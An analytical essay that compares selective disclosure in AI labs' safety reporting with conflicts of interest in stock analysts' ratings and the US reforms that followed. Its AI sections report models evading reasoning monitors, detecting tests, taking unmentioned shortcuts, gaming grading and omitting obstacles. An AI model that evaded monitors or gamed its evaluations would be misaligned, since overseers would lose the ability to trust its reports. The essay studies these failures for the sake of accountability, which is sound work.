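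Investigators with the full list could settle the question by asking reviewers who do not know which incidents were public to rate each one for severity. Suppose the reviewers rate 30 of 80 as serious. If OpenAI had disclosed incidents without regard to severity, about 10 of those 30 would be among the 27 it made public. Finding only two or three there would be strong evidence of concealment, while finding 25 would mean that OpenAI had disclosed most of the serious incidents.

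### Late, missing and thin reports

Some developers have released models before publishing results that would help outsiders judge them. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025, three months before it published the report that Reed and colleagues examined. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new danger tests after a material increase in performance. When Gallagher asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had done additional tests and found the model safe to launch.

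A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this model, which would mean that people used the model for a week before its card was published. That is plausible but unproven. A week's delay is also weak evidence about motive unless the results in the card were unusually bad.

xAI was late with its rules as well as its results. It published a safety framework made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller one in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This was a poor way to treat a new safety rule, but it was not concealment.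 xAI published both the limit and the score, so anyone could see that the model had exceeded it.

Other companies have published so little that there is hardly anything to check for bias. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not release the results. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the model card for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's card for Qwen-2 had only a brief test of how often the model complied with requests about subjects such as fraud and pornography. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) includes a standard reporting form for Alibaba's later Qwen3-4B-Base, with the safety section left blank. That model is small and probably not very dangerous, so Alibaba may have seen little reason to test it.

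Meta's silence is more suspicious than DeepSeek's because Meta had said that results existed, whereas DeepSeek's card does not show whether the company ran any tests. Neither case is enough to calculate what share of bad results a company hides.

System cards can also mislead by describing the released version of a model completely and accurately but omitting its internal use before release, when the risk can be highest. Developers often use new models internally for weeks before release, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get. For example, Claude models broke into three companies during tests, and Anthropic has said that the monitoring it applies to its public products was not in place. Alan Chan of GovAI argued that such incidents suggest published evaluations may not represent how models are used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

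### Selection on ordinary benchmarks

The clearest measured case of selection in AI concerns scores that companies use to advertise their models. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test several private versions there and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

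Even if no one tampers with the votes that determine the scores, a company can mislead readers by publishing only its highest score. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The highest score will, on average, be about two standard deviations above the versions' true level. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the published score will be about 20 points too high.

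A developer that wanted to look safe could run several versions of a danger test and publish the lowest score. The Arena evidence shows that companies choose which results to publish when a ranking helps sell a product, but it doesn't show that they do this with danger tests. On those tests, a low score can make a release easier, but a high one can impress customers.

Outsiders can rarely compare a published result with a second one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

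Where both a developer and a third party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports included none of the test settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for, while the third parties' reports included 16.6% of them. These figures show that most published scores are hard to reproduce, but the divergence figure does not show whether developers' scores were higher.

### Results that made the developer look worse

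Developers also publish results they might have preferred to hide. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. In the system card, it added that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, a type of monitor OpenAI relies on.

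Google was similarly open in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). It reported that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also disclosed that Gemini 4 Argon had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

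Disclosures like these show that the companies do not publish only good news, but they are weaker evidence against subtler kinds of selection. Bad news is easier to publish when it comes with a remedy or a lesson. OpenAI could report that added instructions greatly reduced the omissions in its coding product, and Google used its accident to explain why it does not normally penalise written reasoning. A harder test is whether a company publishes bad results that it has no plan to fix, but outsiders can see only the results it does publish.

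Results on ordinary benchmarks offer a small piece of evidence in the developers' favour. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, well behind the 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A company that published only flattering figures would have left out this comparison.

### Whether companies exaggerate the danger

Some critics suspect that developers' published results overstate how dangerous their models are. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities, and critics made this complaint about Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If they are right, developers have a reason to publish alarming results and leave out the tests on which the model did badly.

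Outside tests give limited support to the suspicion that developers exaggerate their models' dangerous capabilities for publicity. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had no product to sell, and its test showed that the model's skill was real. Anthropic may still have benefited from the publicity, since an accurate warning can also promote a product.

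OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra has had a tougher check. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and it considered this support for the rating. The models had some help, because their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Irregular also reported less alarming results. Still, an independent government body found a very dangerous ability where OpenAI had reported one.

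Alarming results are easier to market in cybersecurity than in biology, so a developer could overstate cyber risks and understate biological ones in the same system card. A study that averaged across the two subjects might then find no bias.

### What comparison would measure selection

Outside testers have sometimes got different results from developers when testing the same models, but the differences are hard to interpret. The three cases in the table come from biology, AI research and cybersecurity. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which METR compares models with human experts.

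| Model and test | Developer's result | Outside result | Main difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, SecureBio's virology test | OpenAI: 59%, the same as the earlier o1 | SecureBio: 44%, against 35% for o1 | OpenAI asked for one right answer, SecureBio for all of them |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, part of RE-Bench | Anthropic: 0.21 | METR: 0.51 | Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable |
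| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | OpenAI: Critical | UK AI Security Institute: result supports Critical; Irregular: none of its hardest challenges solved | Each used its own tests |

In the virology case, OpenAI's version of the test did not show an improvement that SecureBio's version did. Yet SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report on o3, so OpenAI had not ignored an established standard. The gap on RE-Bench is larger and suggests that Anthropic's testers drew out less of the model's ability than METR's did. Google had a similar problem when it gave a model one attempt at a set of AI research tasks and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

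In these cases from biology and AI research, the developer's first figure made the model look less capable, or its progress look smaller, than later results did. But critics chose several of the cases because they were striking, so they aren't evidence of how often developers underestimate their models. The cases also concern weak elicitation and choice of method more than selective publication, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all published the scores that later looked too low.

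A proper comparison would give the developer and an outside tester the same version of a model and the same questions. They would agree beforehand on how many attempts the model gets, how much text it can process, which tools it has and how to count refusals. Any consistent gap between their scores would then reflect the testers' effort and skill. The study would need many tests from several developers, because a model that would get 80% right in the long run can easily score five points higher or lower on 60 questions by chance.

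This would measure elicitation. To measure selection, the outside tester would also need a list of the tests that the developer ran but did not publish, and would repeat a random sample of them. If the model looked about equally dangerous on published and unpublished tests, the developer's omissions would not mislead readers. If it looked much more dangerous on the unpublished ones, the developer's report would be skewed, even if every published score was accurate.

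An easier check uses only published scores. When researchers want results to fall on one side of a threshold, more than expected tend to land just past it. xAI set a limit of 50% on the MASK test, and its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. One such score doesn't prove that results are skewed, and a company may well have trained its model to meet the limit, as the limit is meant to encourage. But if many models' danger scores bunched just below their developers' thresholds, while outside testers' scores for the same models did not, chance would be an unlikely explanation. This check works only where developers set numerical thresholds.

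The EU's AI Office may soon be best placed to measure selection directly, because developers that signed the Code of Practice must give it all their relevant test results. It could compare these with the results made public. Researchers did this for antidepressant trials and found that companies had published almost all the positive ones but fewer than half of the others. The office could publish what percentage of each company's alarming results and what percentage of its reassuring results were made public, without revealing any hazardous details.

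## How banking ties affected analysts' research, and whether investors noticed

Bias is easier to measure in stock research than in system cards. Several analysts usually rate the same company, so a researcher can compare an affiliated analyst, whose employer does investment banking for that company, with analysts whose employers do not. The researcher can then check their advice against the share price over the next year or two. Economists have also studied what analysts leave unpublished by tracking which companies they start and stop covering.

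### How bankers applied pressure

In April 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a complaint against the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston. The complaint quoted an email in which an analyst described the unwritten rules for technology research at the bank. According to the analyst, the technology bankers had imposed these rules to keep corporate clients happy. The rules included saying nothing when there was nothing positive to say, and going along with other analysts instead of contradicting them. The bank settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations.

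Similar stories had circulated for years. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, quote a Morgan Stanley memo, which reached the press in 1992, stating the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". They also cite a press report that Paine Webber had sold Ivax shares to its customers and forced a leading analyst to start covering the company because the share price was falling. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who did not.

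A bank also had good reason to keep an existing client happy. *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that a bank that had led one sale of a company's shares also led the next one 65% of the time, and had a leading or supporting role in it 78% of the time.

Emails and memos prove that some bankers pressured analysts, but investigators and journalists tend to publish the worst messages. Large samples of ratings are a better guide to how much this pressure changed analysts' research.

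### What happened to shares that underwriters recommended

Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The bank that leads such a sale spends months examining the company, so its analyst might know the company best and give the best advice. But the bank also wants to please its client, and if that matters more than the extra knowledge, its analyst's advice should be worse than other analysts' advice.

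In the year after these sales, analysts at the lead underwriter issued 112 buy ratings and analysts at other firms issued 102. The table gives average returns after subtracting the return on companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst said buy | Another firm's analyst said buy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
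| One year from the rating | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which is when a client most needs help. Over a year, the shares they recommended returned about 18.4 percentage points less than those recommended by other analysts. After Michaely and Womack adjusted for company size, industry and the timing of the rating, the gap was 15.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

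Michaely and Womack tested whether the banks that did the most underwriting simply employed worse analysts. They compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of companies that other banks had taken public. The recommendations of other banks' clients performed better at 12 of the 14 banks, even though the same research departments made both sets.

Only three of the 360 ratings in the sample were sell ratings, and none of those three came from an underwriter.

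### Two analysts, one company

Lin and McNichols compared different analysts' ratings of the same company, which ruled out the possibility that underwriters' analysts were more positive because their banks had taken on better companies. They started from 2,400 share sales between 1989 and 1994 by companies that were already publicly traded. For each company, they paired the last rating the lead underwriter's analyst gave before the sale with a rating an unaffiliated analyst gave within 60 days.

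In the 436 pairs, about 80% of the underwriters' ratings were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% of the others. Fewer than 1% of the underwriters' ratings were any kind of sell, compared with almost 6% of the others. On a scale from 1 for a strong buy to 5 for a strong sell, the underwriters' ratings averaged 1.74 and the others averaged 2.10.

The same analysts did not inflate their forecasts of the company's earnings for the current year. The average forecast was 7.04% of the share price for underwriters' analysts and 7.09% for the others. Underwriters' analysts forecast slightly higher growth over five years, at 21.3% a year compared with 20.7%.

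Lin and McNichols suggest that analysts may have slanted the parts of their research that were hardest to check. A company reports its earnings every year, so everyone can see whose forecast was wrong. A buy rating often comes with no date or target, so its author can argue that the shares will rise eventually. This pattern does not hold everywhere. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that underwriters' analysts gave their banks' clients not only better ratings but also more optimistic earnings forecasts than they gave other companies.

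### Silence instead of a sell rating

An analyst who has a negative view of a company but does not want to offend it can stop writing about it. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, looked for this behavior in the records of 523 analysts at 129 brokerages, who together covered 3,774 companies.

Analysts tended to start covering companies when they had good news about them and stop when they had bad news. *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance* (Sun and Liu, 2010) reports that analysts rated newly added companies higher than those they already covered, and that their last ratings before dropping a company were lower. Newly added companies also had the best later earnings, and dropped companies had the worst. *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997), a summary of the research,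 adds that companies no analyst in the sample covered had the lowest returns on equity of all.

Analysts were also slower with bad news when they did publish it. The median gap was 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades.

Sun and Liu used the same database to test whether readers could learn anything from an analyst's decision to drop a company. Among companies with the same rating, the ones that analysts dropped went on to earn less than the ones they kept, even when the last rating had been a strong buy. An analyst's final published rating was therefore out of date and tended to be too favorable. Analysts do not issue a rating when they stop coverage, so investors notice only later, when no new report appears. The evidence from share prices was more mixed than that from earnings.

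Selective coverage can bias the public average even if every published rating is honest. If five analysts privately rate a company 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the scale above, their average is 3, a hold. But if the two who think investors should sell publish nothing, the public sees only 1, 2 and 3, and the average becomes 2, a buy.

The bias is larger when analysts disagree more. If the five had rated the company 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the average would again be 3, but only one analyst would drop out, and the public average would be 2.75. Scherbina (2002), in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, found this pattern in earnings forecasts. The more the published forecasts for a company differed, the more their average exceeded the company's actual earnings.

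Bankers are only one cause of this silence. Analysts also depend on a company's managers for information, and managers can cut off critics. Scherbina's draft describes a 2001 press report that AOL stopped returning calls from two Merrill Lynch analysts after they downgraded its shares. Brokerages also earn commission when customers trade, and buy recommendations are relevant to every customer, while sell recommendations are relevant mainly to those who already own the shares. Separating research from banking would leave both motives in place.

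Analysts sometimes hold back good news too. A company looks good when it earns more than analysts predicted, so an analyst can please its managers by keeping the forecast low. Washington University in St. Louis describes research in which analysts who had learned good news sometimes left it out of their forecasts for the current quarter and put it into their price targets instead. Leaving out either good or bad news helped the company, but an outsider who assumed that missing information was always bad would have misread the omission of good news.

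### Pressure or sincere enthusiasm

Affiliated analysts could be too optimistic on average even if bankers never influenced them, so biased ratings do not prove that bankers corrupted analysts. A company choosing a bank will probably prefer one whose analyst already likes it. Suppose a share is worth $20 and five banks honestly value it at $16, $18, $20, $22 and $24. The company hires the bank that valued it at $24. If the share later trades at $23, only that bank's analyst would recommend it, and would do so in good faith.

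Michaely and Womack admit that their results cannot separate this explanation from pressure. They also consider a psychological version, in which analysts become attached to companies they helped bring to market and overrate them. They described their findings to 31 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they were unflattering to their own profession, but the opinions of 26 people cannot establish what the analysts' motives were.

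Several later tests are more informative. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, by Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), compares the ratings and earnings forecasts that analysts publish at the same time. Analysts who sincerely overrate a company should be too optimistic in both. Among unaffiliated analysts, those with more optimistic ratings did tend to have more optimistic forecasts. The relationship was reversed for affiliated analysts, whose ratings were more optimistic than other analysts' and whose earnings forecasts were more pessimistic. This is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone, but it makes sense if affiliated analysts were helping the company by giving it a high rating to attract buyers and a low forecast that it could easily beat.

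O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, studied how quickly analysts changed their recommendations. Affiliated analysts were slower than others to downgrade a company from a buy or a hold, and faster to upgrade it from a hold. An initially higher opinion of the company would not by itself make an analyst respond slowly to bad news and quickly to good news. But an analyst who admired the company and was reluctant to change their mind might do the same, so the result counts against simple selection more than against the psychological explanation.

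*Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) measured the conflict at 232 firms that employed analysts by the share of each firm's revenue that came from investment banking. This share is the same for every company a firm's analysts cover, so it does not depend on whether a particular company picked the firm because it liked the analyst. Across 110,493 ratings from 1994 to 2003, analysts gave better ratings when their employers relied more on banking. The effect was strongest during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. Ratings were also higher at firms that relied more on trading commissions.

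Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, cited by Agrawal and Chen, found that optimistic ratings generally did not help a bank become the lead underwriter. They helped only in winning a supporting role, and only when a commercial bank led the sale. This complicates the argument that banks pressured analysts to flatter companies in order to win business. Bankers may have overestimated what a good rating could do for them. Or good ratings may have become a condition of being considered at all, in which case a bank would gain nothing by giving one but would lose the client by refusing.

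Some scholars doubt that the conflict did harm. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that favourable research from a company's own underwriter helped the market, because it let the company convey positive inside information that US securities law made too risky to state directly. This argument holds only if underwriters' buy ratings contain real information. Michaely and Womack's results are evidence against that for newly listed companies, but Lin and McNichols' results for established companies fit the argument better.

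Both pressure and sincere enthusiasm probably contributed to analysts' favorable ratings, and no study reliably shows how much each mattered. The distinction matters more to regulators than to investors, who should discount the ratings either way. Rules that stop bankers from setting analysts' pay can reduce pressure, but companies could still hire the bank whose analysts were most enthusiastic about them.

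### Whether share prices allowed for the conflict

A biased rating does little harm if investors allow for the bias. Agrawal and Chen tested whether they did by measuring how share prices moved when analysts changed their ratings. If investors understood the conflict, an upgrade from an analyst whose employer relied heavily on banking revenue should have moved the price only slightly, since investors would expect that analyst to be positive. A downgrade from the same analyst should have moved it a lot, because the analyst had a strong incentive not to issue one. If investors took ratings at face value, the size of the conflict would not have affected how prices moved.

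Investors seem to have taken analysts' conflicts into account. The larger the conflict, the less the price rose after an upgrade and the more it fell after a downgrade. Trading volume was also lower after conflicted upgrades and higher after conflicted downgrades. Over the following year, shares did about equally well regardless of how conflicted the analyst was, which suggests that investors had adjusted for the conflicts by roughly the right amount at the start, even during the bubble.

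Lin and McNichols had found similar evidence that investors took an underwriter's hold rating to mean sell. In the year after a share sale, the price fell by about 0.7% relative to comparable companies when an unaffiliated analyst issued a hold, and by a further 2.2 percentage points when the lead underwriter's analyst did. Investors responded to buy ratings from the two groups in much the same way, and those who followed the underwriters' advice did no worse in the longer run.

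The investors in Michaely and Womack's study were less careful. They may have discounted underwriters' buy ratings a little, since prices rose by 2.7% after those ratings and by 4.4% after other analysts' ratings, but the discount was far too small given how the shares performed over the next year. Shares that only the underwriter recommended held up for about six months. Two years after the companies went public, those shares were 18% behind similar companies on average, while shares that only other analysts recommended were 45% ahead.

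The difference in results probably has several causes. Michaely and Womack studied companies that had just gone public, about which investors had little other information, and their sample covered only two years. Lin and McNichols studied established companies, and counted returns only until the analyst changed the rating or stopped covering the company. Agrawal and Chen measured a bank's general dependence on banking revenue, which is a weaker conflict than having just sold the shares in question. Investors can also push an inflated price up more easily than down, because anyone can buy a share, but someone who does not own it must borrow it to bet against it, which can be expensive. The studies suggest that investors allowed reasonably well for conflicts at well-known companies but poorly at new ones, where they most needed the analyst's help.

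### Small investors took ratings literally

A share price mostly reflects the decisions of people who trade in large amounts, so it can be about right while many other investors are misled. Malmendier and Shanthikumar examined this in a second paper from 2007, *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* They used the size of each trade on the New York Stock Exchange to infer whether a large or small investor had made it, then looked at who bought and sold after analysts published ratings.

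Large investors treated every rating as about one step lower than stated. They bought after a strong buy, traded little after a buy, and sold after a hold. They discounted ratings further when the analyst was affiliated with the underwriter. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after both a buy and a strong buy and doing nothing after a hold. They did not adjust for whether the analyst was affiliated.

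In *Two Tongues*, the same researchers found that small investors responded to ratings and ignored changes in earnings forecasts, while large investors discounted the ratings and followed the forecasts. An analyst could therefore use the rating to please the company and attract small investors, and use the forecast in the same report to protect their reputation among professionals.

These findings are compatible with Agrawal and Chen's. If professionals keep the price about right, a small investor who buys on a slanted rating pays a fair price and may lose little on average, apart from trading costs and the risk of holding too much of one share. Investors lose more when professionals fail to correct the price, as seems to have happened with the new companies Michaely and Womack studied. Small investors may also have followed slanted ratings for reasons other than naivety. Learning which bank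 underwrote which company takes time, and someone investing a few thousand dollars may sensibly decide it isn't worth the trouble.

### Missing reports were harder to read

Investors seem to have been slower to notice what analysts left out. *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (Scherbina, 2008) used the proportion of analysts who had stopped revising their annual earnings forecasts for a company to estimate how much bad news analysts were withholding about it. When this proportion was high, the company tended to report disappointing earnings, and its shares fell around the announcement. An investor could have made money by trading on this measure, so the share price did not yet reflect the missing revisions. Institutions tended to sell as more analysts stopped revising their forecasts, but not by enough to remove the mispricing.

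Later research has found that analysts withhold more when the news is likely to be worse. Walton College's *Beat the Street* reports that they suppress more negative information about companies with poor credit ratings, particularly around when a rating agency downgrades them.

Investors in China face an extreme version of the problem. Shi and Yang (2024), in *The Truth of Silence*, counted 866,871 analysts' reports published there between 2010 and 2023, and only 0.13% of them recommended selling. For each company, Shi and Yang measured the average time since each brokerage had last written about it. Shares in the tenth of companies with the shortest average outperformed shares in the tenth with the longest by 0.99 percentage points a month.

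Chinese companies must disclose when analysts visit them, so Shi and Yang could identify cases where analysts had visited a company and still published nothing. The gap in returns was slightly larger for companies that analysts had visited during the silence (1.08 points a month) than for the others (0.95 points). Silence therefore predicted poor returns even when analysts were paying attention, and not only when they were busy or had lost interest.

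Investors can adjust for a slanted rating by looking up who employs the analyst, but they can adjust for a missing rating only if they know that the analyst would normally have written something by then. Dye's model describes the same problem, in which a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. This probably explains why investors adjusted less well for missing ratings than for overly favorable ones.

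### When advisers admit to a conflict

If small investors do not know about a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment in which students acting as estimators guessed how much money was in jars of coins. They saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and each gave an estimator a written suggestion.

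The experimenters paid one group of advisers more when the estimator's guess was accurate. They paid the other advisers more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Half of the estimators working with these conflicted advisers received a note explaining how the adviser was paid, and their advisers knew in advance that the estimators would receive it.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
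|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Difference | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the advice they received, compared with $3.35 when they did not know about the conflict. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 when the conflict was disclosed, and estimators took off only $2.67 more, so guesses ended up $1.33 higher. As a result, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

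Cain and his colleagues give two reasons why the advice got worse. Advisers who expect estimators to discount their suggestions can exaggerate more to compensate, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once estimators have been warned. Estimators couldn't know how much to discount the advice. The number they had just read also influenced them, as numbers tend to do even when people know they should ignore them.

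*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found similar effects when people estimated house prices. It also found evidence that people consider biased advice more acceptable after a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict of interest in person trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, or when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict.

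Disclosure worked much better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. Those who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice. Stock analysts had no such choice, because the conflict came from how the bank earned its money and only the bank could remove it.

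Wall Street differs from the coin experiment in ways that should make disclosure less harmful. The students were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, whereas analysts work for years under their own names and compete with others who cover the same companies. Advisers in the experiment could also raise a suggestion by any amount, but analysts had only five ratings to choose from. Underwriters' analysts already gave one of the top two about 80% of the time, so most had little room to exaggerate further. The clients with the most money discounted conflicted research even before any rule required banks to warn them.

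Small investors are more like the estimators, since they see a rating, may see a warning next to it, and have to guess how much to discount the rating. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a warning alone would protect them. It did not test requiring advisers to show the evidence behind their advice, which is the kind of disclosure in most proposals for AI reporting. An estimator who could have examined the jar would not have needed to guess how much the adviser was exaggerating.

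## What the 2002–2003 US rules on analysts changed

In the coin experiment, advisers only had to admit a conflict of interest. The US rules for stock analysts of 2002 and 2003 went further. They required banks to publish much more about their ratings and restricted what investment bankers could do to the analysts who wrote them. Ratings became less biased afterwards, most clearly at the banks that regulators had punished, but it is much harder to work out which rules caused the improvement.

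### Four sets of rules in fourteen months

The SEC regulates American brokers alongside industry bodies that it supervises, and two of these, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), acted first. In May 2002 the SEC approved NASD's new Rule 2711 and a revised NYSE Rule 472, which it described as "substantially identical". They took effect that July and covered nearly every firm that published stock research. In February 2003 the SEC added Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC), and in April ten large banks agreed to the Global Settlement. NASD and NYSE tightened their rules that July, partly because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required changes. In 2004 two more banks accepted much the same terms as the Global Settlement.

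Many of the new requirements concerned disclosure. Under Rules 2711 and 472, firms had to state in each research report whether the company it covered was a client. They had to define every rating according to its plain meaning, so a bank could no longer write "hold" when it meant "sell". They also had to print the percentage of all their ratings that were buys, holds and sells, and the percentage of companies in each group that had been banking clients in the past year. A chart of the share price, marked with the dates of the firm's ratings, let readers check the firm's record.

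Regulation AC required analysts to certify that a report reflected their personal views and to disclose whether anyone had paid them in connection with those views. The Global Settlement required each bank to warn on the first page of its reports that it did or sought business with the companies it rated, and to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter.

One disclosure requirement was that a firm that stopped covering a company had to announce this and publish a final report with a rating, unless that was impracticable. The Settlement always required an explanation, while Rule 2711 required one only when there was no final rating. Investors could now tell whether an analyst had dropped a company or just not written about it lately. But an analyst who stopped writing about a company without formally ending coverage did not have to announce it. GAO reviewed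 ten studies of the reforms, and none of the findings it describes concerns this requirement.

The other requirements separated research from banking. The table compares the rules for all firms with the stricter terms of the Settlement.

| | Rules 2711 and 472 (nearly all firms) | Global Settlement (12 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No pay tied to a specific deal; a committee without bankers approves it | Set without bankers' input and based largely on the accuracy of the research |
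| Supervision | Bankers may not supervise analysts | Separate reporting lines, offices and legal staff; bankers have no say in the research budget |
| Contact | Bankers may check the facts in a draft report | Bankers may ask about a deal only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present |
| Choice of companies | No equivalent rule | Bankers have no say in whether an analyst covers a particular company |
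| Pitching for banking business | Banned from July 2003 | Banned |

The July 2003 amendments also banned retaliation against an analyst who criticised a banking client. The fourth row shows the difference most relevant to selective publication. No specific rule stopped a banker at a firm outside the Settlement from urging an analyst not to start covering a troubled client.

### Fewer buy ratings

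By June 2003, analysts were issuing three buy ratings for every sell, down from 35 at the peak. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006) traced this decline in *Buys, holds, and sells*, using 438,000 ratings that 463 banks and brokers had issued since January 1996. The share of buys began to fall in mid-2000, two years before Rule 2711 took effect, so the end of the stock market bubble must explain some of the decline, but Barber and colleagues attribute part of it to the rule. After the rule took effect, buy ratings also fell faster at the banks that would join the Settlement than at other firms.

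A firm may be embarrassed if it has to publish that 90% of its ratings are buys. The percentages can also help investors, because a buy rating should mean more from a firm that rarely issues one. According to LeCompte, who summarises research for investors, shares upgraded to buy did 0.5 percentage points a month better when the upgrade came from the least enthusiastic brokers than when it came from the most enthusiastic. Downgrades were more valuable when they came from enthusiastic brokers, a gap that the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* puts at 0.46 points a month.

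The estimators in the coin experiment knew their advisers were biased but not by how much. A list of a firm's past ratings gives investors a better idea of how much to discount the next one. But most of the ratings in this sample came before the disclosure rule, so the results show that the percentages would have been useful, not that investors used them.

*Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (2013) examined the percentages that 50 large brokers disclosed between 2003 and 2011. The share of buys slowly rose again, while the share of banking clients among those buys fell. Upgrades to buy did worse at brokers that disclosed more banking clients among their buys. But when a broker started covering a company with a buy rating, the recommendation did better if the broker had a high share of buys, which an investor would not expect from the earlier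 study. The disclosed figures were informative, but a small investor would have struggled to use them.

### Optimism no longer followed the banking business

A fall in buy ratings does not prove the conflict weakened, since honest analysts also became more pessimistic as share prices fell. A better test is whether affiliated analysts still rated companies more favourably than other analysts did.

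*Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) compared the ten original Settlement banks with other firms from July 1995 to December 2003. Before the rules, the odds that a new rating would be optimistic were 50% higher if the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares. For example, if other analysts had a 60% chance of issuing an optimistic rating, underwriters' analysts would have had a 69% chance. After the rules, this effect largely disappeared.

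The Settlement banks changed most. Before the rules, their ratings were distributed much like those of the other firms. Afterwards they were twice as likely as the others to give a stock a pessimistic rating, and they rated about as many stocks pessimistically as optimistically. Share prices also reacted as if a hold from these banks now meant hold, while a hold from the other firms still seemed to be a disguised sell.

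A fuller study, *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009), compared ratings from November 2000 to August 2002 with ratings from September 2002 to December 2004. In the later period, optimistic ratings were rarer and more informative to investors, while neutral and pessimistic ratings were more common and less informative. Analysts affiliated with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it optimistically, but they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically.

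The last two findings suggest that the reforms did more to stop analysts from praising clients than to make them criticise clients. An earlier version of the paper, Wang and Kadan's *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, concluded that the rules had only "partially achieved their goal". It found that analysts in general avoided pessimistic ratings of companies that had recently sold shares, and that affiliated analysts did so even more. Unaffiliated analysts may have hoped their employers would win the work of handling the next share sale. They may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the companies' managers, a motive the separation rules did not address.

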